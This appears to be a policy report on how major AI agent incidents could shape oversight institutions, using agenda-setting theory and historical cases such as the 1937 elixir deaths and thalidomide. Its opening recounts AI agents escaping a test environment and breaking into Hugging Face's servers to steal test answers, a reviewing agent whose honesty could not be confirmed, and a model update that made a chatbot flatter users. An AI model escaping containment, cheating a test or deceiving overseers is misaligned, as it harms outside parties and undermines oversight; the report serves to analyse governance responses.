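# How the first major AI agent incidents could shape the institutions that govern AI

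## The question, the possible outcomes and how to tell them apart

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident", and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called it "possibly the first of its kind".

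What does an event like this do to the institutions that govern AI? Responses to the first disasters of other technologies have differed greatly. Some disasters led to an agency or board that still operates decades later. Others led to hurried laws that critics said did more harm than good, and many led to nothing.

People often assume that institutions change only under pressure. *Architecture Without an Architect? (2026)*, an essay on the global governance of AI, states this assumption bluntly: "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis." The essay also offers climate change as a warning, since action remains difficult even though scientists largely agree about the problem. So a crisis, or at least a slow one, is not enough by itself.

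The size of the harm does not by itself determine how institutions respond, as past shocks listed in AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) illustrate. In 1972 the American public learned that researchers in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Congress passed the National Research Act two years later, and the review boards that followed still vet research on human subjects at federally funded institutions. Mad cow disease had little to do with genetically modified crops, but it contributed to opposition to them that led to national bans across Europe. Covid-19 killed millions, but the suspicion that it escaped from a laboratory had produced no significant change in policy by 2023. AI Impacts warns that it did not study all of its examples closely, so they are better as illustrations than as data.

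### AI agents and their accidents

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as code, files and the internet. A chatbot answers a question and stops, while an agent asked to fix a bug will read the files, edit them, run the tests, read the error messages and try again, often without a person approving each step.

There is no sharp line between the two. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. To count as an agent, a system had to work with little supervision, break a broad goal into smaller ones, change things in its environment and cope with vague instructions. In practice, it had to make at least three tool calls by itself, which is a low bar. By comparison, the agents in the July incident took about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident,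 METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

When ordinary software fails, an engineer can usually repeat the input, reproduce the failure and look for the faulty line. Agents' long runs make this much harder. *Beyond Predictable Paths (2026)*, a paper on how to report security incidents that involve agents, lists what a full description of an agent may need: its permissions, the state of its memory, its tools and their versions, the other agents it is connected to, the messages they exchanged and the logs. Much of this changes while the agent works. No security reporting standard for agents existed when the paper appeared in September 2026.

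Agents can also hurt people who never chose to use them. As Staufer and colleagues point out, a chatbot mostly does harm through a user who acts on its output, for example by running malicious code it wrote, whereas an agent can hack a website itself. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that people have fewer chances to step in before an agent's mistake takes effect, and that where several agents work together, errors can pass from one to the next and make it hard to decide who is liable. A company and its customer can settle in a contract who pays when a product fails, but Hugging Face had no such contract for OpenAI's test. Harm to outsiders is one of the standard reasons for having public oversight.

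The developer may also not know what its agent did, or why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) treats an agent incident as the result of a chain of causes. The chain starts with choices in training and design, runs through the circumstances of the particular task, such as an unclear instruction or a web page with hidden commands in it, and ends in an error by the agent, such as misreading the situation. To trace it, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the tools, most of which the developer holds.

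Even the developer can fail to work out what its models did or why. Ezell and colleagues cite an April 2025 update that made one of OpenAI's chat models flatter its users. OpenAI's best account of this mild fault was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause it. In the July incident, at least a week passed before OpenAI realised that its own models were the intruders, The Decoder reported. The outside researchers who then examined the records had so much to read that they relied on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the hack. They did not think that agent had deceived them, but one of the researchers, Ajeya Cotra, told the news outlet Axios that they had no way to confirm this (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

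### Incidents and near misses

"Incident" here means an event in which an AI system causes harm or narrowly avoids causing it. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. This broad usage is close to that of the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public collection of such events.

Official definitions tend to be narrower. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the European Union's AI Act both require actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property or the environment. The OECD uses a separate term, "hazard", for events that could plausibly lead to such harm. California's SB 53, a law on the companies that build the most capable models, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three of them require actual harm. The fourth covers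 a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. New York replaced its own earlier draft, which had set the threshold at 100 people dead or seriously injured, or a billion dollars of damage, with California's definition.

What anyone has to report depends on how the law defines an incident. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an agent could break into another company's servers without injuring anyone and fall outside that clause.

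There is a good case for including near misses. The Belfer Center, a policy research centre at Harvard, argues that many of the obstacles to investigating a cyberattack shrink or disappear when at least one safeguard has held. Mature hazardous industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing so in AI. The political difficulty is that a near miss leaves no victims to press for a response.

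Most incidents of either kind change no institution. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reports that the AI Incident Database has recorded more than 1,200 incidents since its launch in November 2020, and far fewer oversight bodies have been founded. The share of incidents that change institutions is probably even smaller than this comparison suggests, because the database depends on journalists, who pick events that grab attention, and the events they pass over are even less likely to have changed anything. A history of only the disasters that produced agencies would therefore badly overstate the odds, so incidents that faded have to count as cases too.

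### Kinds of oversight body

An oversight body is an organisation with a standing task of investigating, coordinating, setting standards for or licensing a risky activity. These tasks require quite different powers, and people who demand "an agency for AI" after an incident may have any of five kinds of body in mind.

An incident response team receives reports of computer security incidents, gives advice and coordinates repairs. The classic example is the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up in December 1988 after a self-replicating program infected many research and defence computers. In its announcement, DARPA (1988) reasoned that no single organisation could keep all the necessary expertise in house. The team would connect experts, affected users and officials, and serve as a focal point for finding and repairing weaknesses, but none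 of its listed tasks involved giving orders.

An investigating board finds the causes of accidents and recommends changes, but does not regulate or punish. Congress has charged the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) with investigating every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents in other forms of transport. Christopher Hart, a former chairman, stressed in a presentation that the board does not determine blame or liability and "can only recommend".

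A standard setter writes down good practice for others to follow. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a guide to handling computer security incidents. TechTarget's *CERT Computer Emergency Readiness Team* summarizes the guide's process as "contain, eradicate and recover". A private company can choose whether to follow the guide, unless a law or a customer requires it.

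A licensing regulator decides who may carry out an activity. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies pilots, aircraft and airlines, and can suspend or revoke their certificates. Licensing is by far the strongest of the powers described here, and the only one that can routinely stop a dangerous activity before the first accident.

An industry self-regulator is a body that companies create to hold each other to common rules. American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, and it inspects its members' plants. Companies can set up such a body without waiting for a legislature, though its authority depends largely on the members who fund it.

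Sectors usually combine several of these. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* describes how transport boards look for root causes and how their findings feed into safety measures. In cybersecurity, the US government has moved from relying on standards towards mandatory reporting in selected domains. A body that only advises is likely to meet less resistance than one that can shut a business down, and to be easier to ignore.

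### Durable, excessive or forgotten

The three outcomes that matter most for the cases that follow are a durable body, an overreaction and forgetting. The definitions are specific to this report, and other cut-offs would be defensible.

A body counts as durable if it still has its main powers and budget ten years after its creation, whether or not it has kept its name. Ten years is arbitrary, but it is long enough for the original scandal to fade and for many of the officials who responded to it to leave. No body founded in response to the July 2026 incident can qualify before 2036. Until then, the best available evidence of durability is how closely a new body resembles those that lasted.

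An overreaction is a response whose costs or restrictions are out of proportion to the risk, judged on evidence rather than speed. A law can be excessive even if it took a long time to pass. DARPA announced CERT the month after the attack that prompted it, but CERT is hard to describe as excessive because it had no power to compel anyone.

Overreaction is the hardest of the three to establish, because it requires estimating the harm that the response prevented, which nobody can observe. With AI, the evidence also arrives late. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers can entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Judgments of overreaction therefore deserve less confidence than judgments of durability, which often require only looking up a statute and a budget.

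Forgetting means that attention returns to its earlier level within about two years and no new power, money or duty remains. Years after the Covid-19 outbreak, people were still arguing about whether the virus came from a laboratory, so the lack of policy change that AI Impacts recorded in 2023 was a stalemate rather than forgetting. These outcomes therefore do not cover every possibility.

The outcomes can also overlap. A body can be both durable and an overreaction if it keeps its powers and budget for decades while its rules do more harm than good. Whatever protects a useful body from repeal will usually protect a wasteful one as well. Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops, though they are rules and not a body, show how this might happen. AI Impacts describes the moratorium that resulted from mad cow disease as still in force in 2023, though it rates the disease as having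 low relevance to those crops. Whether the restrictions are disproportionate depends on evidence about the crops themselves, not on the cattle disease.

### The questions every case answers

We ask the same six questions about each later case, so that we can compare a poisonous medicine of the 1930s with a server break-in of 2026. There are too few cases for statistics, and the answers are often related (a clear cause makes a proposal easier to write, for instance), so we can use them to compare cases but not to derive a formula.

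1. How much harm did the incident do, and to whom? The identity of the victims may matter as much as their number. Alongside Tuskegee, AI Impacts credits the National Research Act to a study at Willowbrook in New York, where researchers deliberately infected mentally ill children with hepatitis. Dolly, the cloned sheep, harmed nobody, and still appears on the same list as a contributor to Europe's bans on modified crops.

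2. Was the cause clear? After an airliner crashed in 2008, investigators could list a failed relay, a mechanic's decision that the plane was safe to fly, a phone call in the cockpit, a skipped checklist and wing slats in the wrong position. A list like that tells a legislator what to fix. The July 2026 incident got a shorter look at first: the evaluation group METR agreed to a brief review of specific questions, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* distinguishes from a comprehensive investigation of root causes.

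3. Was a proposal ready? Officials who want to act within weeks will mostly use what already exists, whether that is a draft bill, a foreign model or an organisation with room for a new task. In 1988 DARPA already sponsored a software institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and placed CERT's coordination centre there.

4. Who gained from keeping the new body alive? Budgets come round again long after the public has stopped paying attention. Somebody then has to want the body enough to ask for its money: the people who use its warnings, perhaps, or companies that prefer one predictable rule to many.

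5. What was its legal basis? Congress gave the NTSB its task, and only Congress can take it away. CERT began as one defence agency's decision, which that agency could in principle have reversed. An executive order falls in between, since the next president can revoke it with a signature.

6. Who opposed it, and when? Opponents may be companies that would bear the costs, existing agencies guarding their territory, or people who accept the danger and think the remedy is wrong. Those who fight a body at its founding often succeed in trimming its powers, and if they lose they can try again at the next budget.

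## How researchers explain when a shock changes policy

Opponents who lose the first fight over a new oversight body can often wait and try again once the public stops paying attention. Since the 1970s, political scientists have tried to explain why attention fades and why some shocks still produce lasting institutions. They mostly studied American federal politics, so their theories may apply less well to treaties or to countries where one party controls the legislature.

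### Why attention fades

In *Up and down with ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) proposed that many domestic problems in the United States go through an "issue-attention cycle" of five stages. In the first stage, the problem is already bad and some experts are alarmed, but few other people have noticed. In the second, a dramatic event frightens the public, who are also confident that somebody can fix the problem quickly. In the third, which is central to the theory, people gradually realise that a solution would be expensive and that part of the problem comes from arrangements they benefit from. For example, cars cause smog, but millions of people like having a car. Interest declines in the fourth stage, as some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and others get bored, and a newer problem takes over the news. In the fifth, the old problem gets only occasional attention.

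Downs expected this of problems that meet three conditions. The problem hurts a minority, usually under 15 per cent of the population. Its causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority. And it is not exciting in itself, or no longer is. AI agents that break into a company's servers fit the first two conditions well, because the break-ins directly hurt few people, while many people and firms find agents useful.

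Institutions can outlast the public attention that led to their creation. Downs claimed that those created during the enthusiastic stage "almost always persist", and gave the example of the Office of Economic Opportunity, an anti-poverty agency that was still operating in 1972. But Congress replaced the agency with a successor in 1975 and abolished the successor in 1981.

Downs had relied on impressions rather than data. To test his idea, Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, coded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. More than half of the changes in energy, for instance, came in the 1970s, the decade of the energy crisis. Activity fell after the peak but stayed above its earlier level. In the areas where they reported a before-and-after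 comparison, it was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before it. Some of that rise may reflect the growth of the federal government over the same years. Much of the later activity involved replacing organisations with successors, so the disappearance of an organisation's name does not prove that its work ended.

Peters and Hogwood also noticed that Downs never made clear whether people realise the costs before or after the government acts. The order matters a lot because opponents who realise the costs first only have to block a proposal. Once an agency exists, with staff, a budget and people who depend on it, they have to abolish it, which is usually harder. This is an argument for moving fast after an incident.

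### Three streams and a window

Policymaking involves officials noticing problems, experts working out options, and officials choosing among them. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that these activities are largely separate and can happen in any order. He called them streams, and *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains how each one works.

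In the problem stream, officials take seriously only a few of the many problems they could worry about. A disaster can push a problem up the list, but Kingdon doubted that the problem would stay there unless the disaster reinforced a worry "already in the back of people's minds". The policy stream moves much more slowly. Researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and interest groups pass ideas around for years, changing them as people object. The ideas that survive tend to be technically workable, affordable, acceptable to specialists and to the public, and plausible to elected politicians. The politics stream consists of the national mood, pressure from interest groups and changes of government.

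A policy window is the short period in which all three line up. Someone still has to connect them, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They may be politicians, officials or leaders of interest groups, and they keep a favoured proposal ready while they wait for a problem to attach it to. Most windows close before anyone uses them.

On this account, the proposal often predates the incident and may have been written to address another problem. A law passed after a break-in by AI agents could be based more on an old bill about chatbots than on what investigators learned about the break-in. Cairney and Zahariadis also point out that attention may last only when policymakers know that a solution exists. If there are no proposals, policymakers may therefore lose interest sooner, as well as having nothing to adopt while they are still interested.

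Kingdon's theory is popular, but researchers often use it loosely. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 3,459 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the framework, but only 334 met their standard for applying it. They also repeat an earlier review's complaint that researchers use the same terms but define them differently. This looseness is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to predict the effects of an AI incident. If the main sign of an open policy window is that a law passed, the theory can explain any outcome afterwards but can't predict it. A network of researchers has responded by agreeing on testable hypotheses.

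Researchers have even less evidence on what policy entrepreneurs do in an emergency. *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, a book that studies three fast crises and three slow ones, starts from the observation that researchers know much more about how these entrepreneurs behave in normal times.

### Long stability, sudden change

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones followed whole policy areas over decades and described long periods of near standstill interrupted by large changes. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, after a theory of biological evolution. Restating the theory in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (2006), Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues attributed the pattern to limited attention. Congress and the president can deal with only a few prominent issues at a time, so they leave the rest to small communities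 of specialists, made up of the agencies, committees and interest groups that care about each issue.

When one interest dominates such a community, it has a "policy monopoly". A monopoly needs an institution in charge and a simple, attractive image of what the institution does. American civilian nuclear power had both while people associated it with economic progress and expertise. Outside complaints achieved little during that time because the specialists could respond with small adjustments. Baumgartner and Jones call this negative feedback and compare it to a thermostat.

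The monopoly is in danger once the policy's public image changes. When opponents of nuclear power got people to associate it with danger and environmental damage, politicians and agencies that had stayed away felt entitled to intervene. Each newcomer attracted more press coverage, which attracted more newcomers. This positive feedback can turn a modest trigger into a large change. American crime policy is another example. In the late 1960s, amid rising crime and urban riots, press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings on crime all increased together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972.

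Baumgartner and colleagues compare the process to dropping grains onto a pile of sand. Most grains cause a small slide or none, but occasionally one no bigger than the others sets off a huge slide. This helps explain why the number of deaths is such a poor guide to the policy response. It also limits the theory, because researchers can expect a huge slide eventually but can't predict which grain will cause it.

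In this theory, some changes last because the newcomers rewrite the rules and set up institutions that give them a share of the power. Those institutions stay in place when the issue goes back to the specialists, who now include different people. A response that only adds money or issues guidance leaves the old group of specialists intact and, on this view, is easier to undo.

### What counts as a focusing event

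Kingdon had written about focusing events without pinning the term down. Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), and in an article the following year, gave it a definition that researchers could check against cases. The event has to meet five conditions:

- It is sudden. Those who normally control the issue have little time to prepare a response. A harm that builds up over years does not qualify, however large it becomes.
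- It is relatively rare. Road accidents kill far more people than airliner crashes do, but they happen every day, so each one gets little national attention.
- It does harm, or shows that greater harm is possible. The second half of this condition lets in near misses.
- The harm falls mainly on one place or one community of interest, such as a profession or an industry. Victims who are close together, or already know each other, find it easier to organise.
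- The public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time. Officials and companies therefore cannot agree on an explanation before anyone else hears the news.

AI incidents can easily fail the last condition, because the developer can often decide when to disclose them. By the time an incident becomes public, the company may have fixed the fault and decided how to describe it.

Birkland used news coverage and congressional hearings to measure how attention changed after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He also looked at who testified and what they talked about. The testimony matters because hearings on disaster relief and building codes both count as attention, but only a hearing on building codes is likely to prevent much damage next time.

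His most useful result is probably the contrast between earthquakes and hurricanes. Both destroy property over a wide area, hurricanes more often, and attention rose after both. But an organised community of seismologists, engineers and officials worked on earthquakes, and after each one they could use that attention to argue in Congress for prevention, through research and safer buildings. No comparable national group worked on hurricanes, and discussion after a storm was mostly about relief for the places it had hit.

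Environmental protection had strong advocates in the debate over oil spills. Congress had argued about liability for spills for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power were already organised before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, so the accident intensified their fight without settling it.

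Birkland concluded that a sudden "focusing event" helps groups that want change more than groups that do not. Groups seeking change normally struggle to get an issue into the news, and a disaster puts it there without effort on their part. Their opponents then try to contain the issue, typically by calling the event a freak accident or saying that existing rules can handle it. Where nobody is organised to press for change, a focusing event may produce little beyond relief payments. Birkland and Schwaeble stress in their 2019 review, *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, that the effects of such events vary over time and across policy areas.

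### Learning, and plans written for show

A law passed after a disaster may have little to do with the disaster's causes. In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland studied aviation security, homeland security, earthquakes and hurricanes to find out when governments learn from such events. Nobody can observe learning inside an institution, so he looked at whether people debated what had caused the damage and whether the policy they adopted reflected that debate. If a legislature passes a measure that nobody connected to the causes, it may have copied a neighbour's policy or adopted whatever proposal was available.

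Birkland distinguished changes in policy tools, such as a new inspection rule, from changes in how people understand the problem and from changes in political tactics. An advocate who discovers that a bill passes more easily when presented as a national security measure has learned something, but that does not make planes or computers safer. Useful learning was more likely where the media and a large part of the public cared, where advocates existed, and where people had already developed ideas to draw on. Much of this repeats Kingdon, but Birkland's test is stricter, because a new law passed through an open policy window would still fail it if the law addressed the wrong cause.

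Sometimes the only response to a shock is a document. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke coined the term "fantasy documents" for plans to control disasters that nobody knows how to control, such as an enormous oil spill in open water or a nuclear war. The plans reassure the public, and perhaps the people who write them, that someone is in charge. Birkland later applied the term to the "lessons learned" reports that officials publish after disasters, often before anyone has established what went wrong. An AI company or ministry could produce such a plan in good faith. A rehearsal, and someone with the money and authority to carry the plan out, are better signs that it would work than its length.

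### Attention without a law

Most of this research measures attention, but governments can hold hearings on an issue without creating an agency or funding it. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, still treats it as an open puzzle why governments put some policies on the agenda and never adopt them.

Baumgartner and Jones concede the point but say that major change still requires attention, even though opponents often weaken a reform when the decision is made. Work by Jones and two colleagues in the same collection suggests why. They compared what Americans told pollsters was the country's most important problem with what the federal government did. The two matched more closely where an institution could act easily than where procedure made action hard, as it does for statutes. A burst of public alarm about AI should therefore lead to hearings and speeches first, and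 may never lead to a statute.

The reply is mostly right about statutes, but not every institution needs one. DARPA founded CERT without a statute, and agencies can use their existing powers without much public attention.

### The disasters nobody studies

The other objection is that researchers and advocates tend to pick cases by their outcome. They start with a famous disaster and the law that followed it, then list the conditions that were present, but the disaster is often famous partly because of the law.

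A made-up example shows how badly studying only the successful cases can mislead. Suppose 100 disasters happen, 10 of them lead to a lasting agency, and in 9 of those 10 somebody had a proposal ready. A ready proposal then looks close to essential. But if somebody also had a proposal ready in 81 of the 90 disasters that led to nothing, the success rate is 10 per cent both with a proposal (9 in 90) and without one (1 in 10), so the proposal made no difference. If only 9 of the 90 failures had a ready proposal, the rates would be 50 per cent with one and about 1 per cent without. The successful cases are the same in both versions, so researchers who study only those cases can't tell whether a ready proposal matters.

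Claims about the conditions under which a shock changes policy deserve more trust when someone has looked for the same conditions among shocks that didn't change it. Birkland's method partly allows this, because he followed series of events of the same kind, including many that changed little. Peters and Hogwood counted organisational changes across the whole federal government, which avoids favouring famous agencies but leaves out every event that produced no such change. Comparing similar events with different outcomes also helps. None of these methods fully works for AI, where incidents are recent and any list omits those that companies kept quiet.

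### Warning shots

People who write about extreme risks from AI have taken up these ideas mainly through the term "warning shot", meaning a limited incident that shows a larger danger before it arrives. Many of them think catastrophe from AI is too abstract to move politicians, and that a visible accident would make the danger concrete. Some use the term more broadly to include the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which surprised people and drew governments' attention, though it was not an accident. New institutes and summits followed, but no binding international agreement.

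Earlier evidence from Washington gives some reason for doubt. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, analysed 63 AI strategy documents that the US federal government published or collected between 2016 and 2020. Forty of them mentioned at least one event about technical progress, economic adoption, military competition or expert concerns. Only 10 mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest over social or ethical harm, although the press had covered self-driving car crashes and wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition. The documents mostly used events as reasons to develop AI faster.

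Schiff used a looser definition of a focusing event than Birkland's, coded the documents alone, and looked mostly at the executive branch, so the study could have missed effects on Congress or public opinion. It also predates ChatGPT and capable agents. It does show that officials who read about an incident may treat it as an example of a different problem from the one that worried its victims.

#### Preparing in advance, or waiting

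Kingdon's theory implies fairly directly that advocates should prepare before a shock. If attention lasts weeks and a workable proposal takes years, the drafting has to come first. Besides a draft bill, those who favour this approach want ways to detect incidents early (tests of models, reporting systems, protection for whistleblowers), officials who already know whom to call, and an explanation ready for the first few days, while journalists are still deciding whether the story is about one faulty model or about how companies build AI in general.

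Critics inside the same movement think that hoping for a warning shot is a mistake, and some find it callous. Their main argument is that people will see the larger danger in an incident only if they already understand how such a thing could happen, so most of the persuading has to come beforehand. If an AI system that manages hospital equipment started killing patients, one hospital might blame a power cut, another might blame a software update, and a family might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the common cause, many people would have settled on another explanation or moved on.

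A near miss is even harder to interpret, because some people see it as evidence that disaster was close and others as evidence that the safeguards worked. Weak early systems also tend to fail in clumsy or funny ways, and people get used to these failures as companies patch them one by one. Some critics add that an unlimited incident may happen without a limited one before it. Others reject the assumption that politicians need a disaster before they act, pointing out that governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had detonated one.

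Both camps want the explaining and drafting done early, so in practice they disagree less than they seem to. They differ over whether to put scarce effort into preparing for a few days of intense attention or into winning support steadily, whether or not those days come. Birkland's earthquake cases support doing some of both, because the seismologists were useful after an earthquake as a result of the work they had kept up since the last one.

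#### When the wrong plan is ready

Preparation helps whoever has prepared, even if their plan is bad. Some writers on AI draw this lesson from the Iraq war. George W. Bush ran for president in 2000 as a sceptic of nation-building, and his administration was divided over foreign policy. One faction wanted to topple hostile governments, and its allies had been calling for regime change in Iraq since the late 1990s. Although Iraq had no part in the attacks of 11 September 2001, the attacks made that faction's general view of the world look right. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq to remove weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist.

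An AI disaster could similarly empower people whose proposals don't address its cause. If a terrorist misused a model, for example, people who fear that AI will escape human control might gain influence, or people who want the military to build it faster, although neither group's programme would address the misuse. The comparison is limited because the 2001 attacks killed almost 3,000 people, and a president can direct a war far more freely than anyone can create a regulator. Still, it undercuts advocates' assumption that a shock would favour their own proposals. It also shows that a good plan may not be adopted even if it is ready. The State Department had organised detailed studies of how to govern Iraq after an invasion, but the Pentagon officials in charge largely ignored them.

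#### Conditions for international action

Agreement between countries seems to need even more preparation. One list of conditions, written with AI in mind, includes an institution that governments already trust, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, aligned political interests, and a ready solution. The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 met most of these conditions. Its fallout reached much of Europe, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had nuclear experts and counted the Soviet Union as a member. Within five months, governments adopted two binding conventions, one on early notification and one on assistance. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same top severity rating, but the international response was a non-binding action plan.

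Much of the groundwork for a policy change can be in place before the shock, as it was for the ozone treaty. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain industrial gases could destroy the ozone layer. Governments signed a framework convention in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the hole over Antarctica. They then agreed limits on the gases in the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

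This list comes from a handful of famous cases, so the selection problem fully applies to it. Covid-19 is a useful check because it met several of the conditions. The World Health Organization already existed, the harm spread worldwide, and vaccines arrived within a year. Governments still needed more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement. They adopted it in 2025 without the United States and before finishing the rules for sharing pathogens.

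## Drug, aviation and nuclear disasters that created lasting bodies, 1937 to 1980

The United States reshaped its oversight of medicines, airliners and nuclear plants after well-known disasters. Similar failures had happened earlier in each field and changed little, so the famous cases can be compared with them.

### A poisonous medicine and the law of 1938

In 1937 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforced a 1906 law that dealt mainly with impure products and false labels and did not forbid harmful drugs. *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* (Cavers, 1939) explains that even a lethal medicine was legal if its strength met the maker's own standard and its label was accurate. David Cavers, a law professor, had helped draft a replacement for the 1906 law and admitted that this made him a biased judge.

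Rexford Tugwell, an assistant secretary of agriculture, started work on the replacement in early 1933. Senator Royal Copeland introduced it that June without having read all of it. Food, drug and cosmetics companies had interests in every congressional district, and newspapers that depended on their advertising mostly ignored the bill. The companies could probably have done more to kill it, but a public victory might have convinced customers that the companies couldn't withstand regulation, so they tried to narrow the bill instead. Congress spent years arguing over who should police advertising and how many shipments of a mislabelled product the FDA could seize at once. Apple growers, who sprayed their fruit with lead and arsenic, wanted judges to be able to overrule the government's limits on those poisons.

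In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an effective new drug against streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), an article in the FDA's magazine, reports that the company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance and began shipping it in September. The mixture killed more than 100 people in 15 states, and *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Wax, 1995) puts the number at 105.

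Almost all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the 240 gallons Massengill had made. They went through thousands of order slips and tracked down 200 salesmen, one of whom talked only after the Texas authorities had jailed him. They recovered all but about six gallons. The only legal ground for the seizures was the product's name, Elixir Sulfanilamide, because "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol and this one contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", Ballentine writes, the FDA could not have charged the company with anything. The company paid $26,100 in fines (Gaw, 2015, *Drugs that will take little lives*).

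The bill's history supports the claim that the disaster changed what the law required. This is narrower than the common scholarly view that new regulation follows tragedy, which Carpenter and Sin (2007) note in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, a study of this law. Earlier drafts of the bill would have given the FDA a better reason to seize the elixir, but they did not require a company to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Cavers thought the disaster could well have happened under any of those drafts.

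After the deaths, Copeland introduced a separate bill to keep each new drug off the market until the secretary of agriculture found it safe. Representative Virgil Chapman wrote a fuller version, and a House committee added it to the main bill. The final text required the maker of a new drug to submit its safety tests, the drug's composition, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. If the secretary did nothing for 60 days, the maker could start selling the drug. The secretary could extend the wait to 180 days and, after a hearing, refuse a drug whose tests were inadequate or showed it to be unsafe.

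The disaster therefore gave the FDA its most important power and probably sped up a stalled bill. Cavers saw little reason at any point in those five years to doubt that Congress would pass something, so the disaster does not explain the whole law. The opposition also continued. The apple growers won part of what they wanted in 1938, and Congress put another agency in charge of policing advertising.

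There was also less public outcry than the usual story suggests. Five months after the law passed, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill. Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) argues that the FDA and its allies in Congress shaped how people understood the disaster. According to a former FDA employee's summary of the evidence, in a review of the book for Asterisk, the press gave the deaths limited coverage and largely ignored the African-American men who made up most of the victims. (Gaw writes that most were children, but a medical tally from 1938 counted 34 children among the 105 dead.) The secretary of agriculture's report, which Congress had requested, presented the deaths as avoidable. It included a letter from the mother of six-year-old Joan Nidiffer and a photograph of the girl, who was white.

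Other drugs had done serious harm before Elixir Sulfanilamide. Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, complained in 1937 that dinitrophenol had been killing and blinding people for years, and that cinchophen, a drug for rheumatism, had caused fatal liver damage. The FDA's bill was before Congress for much of that time, so having a proposal ready was not enough to get a law passed. The elixir differed mainly in that it killed about a hundred people within weeks and all of it came from one company.

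The 1938 act gave the new power to the FDA, which already had inspectors and a budget, so no new agency was needed. Only Congress could repeal the act. Drug companies eventually came to depend on the FDA's rules too. A review in Asterisk compares drug development under the FDA to a smooth but expensive toll road, and most companies prefer that expense to guessing what evidence doctors and courts will accept. The power to review new drugs has easily passed the ten-year test of durability, though the review also reports that the agency recently lost an estimated 15 per cent of its employees.

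Thalidomide led to the FDA's next large gain in power, though it did most of its harm abroad. Many pregnant women took the sedative for morning sickness, and it caused birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. In the United States, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had held up its approval by asking for more safety data. The manufacturer had still given it to about 20,000 Americans in trials, and 17 of the women who took it while pregnant reported babies with deformities, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Senator Estes Kefauver had a bill before Congress, partly meant to lower drug prices, that was losing support. In July 1962 his subcommittee leaked Kelsey's story to the *Washington Post*, and Congress passed the bill in October. By then it had lost most of its price provisions, according to *Orphans in the Market*. The new law required companies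 to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. Critics such as the Cato Institute object that thalidomide's problem was safety, which the 1938 law already covered. The FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the 1962 law and 15.7 in the decade after it. Some of the missing drugs probably didn't work, so the drop alone doesn't show that the law was an overreaction.

### From a mid-air collision to an independent investigator

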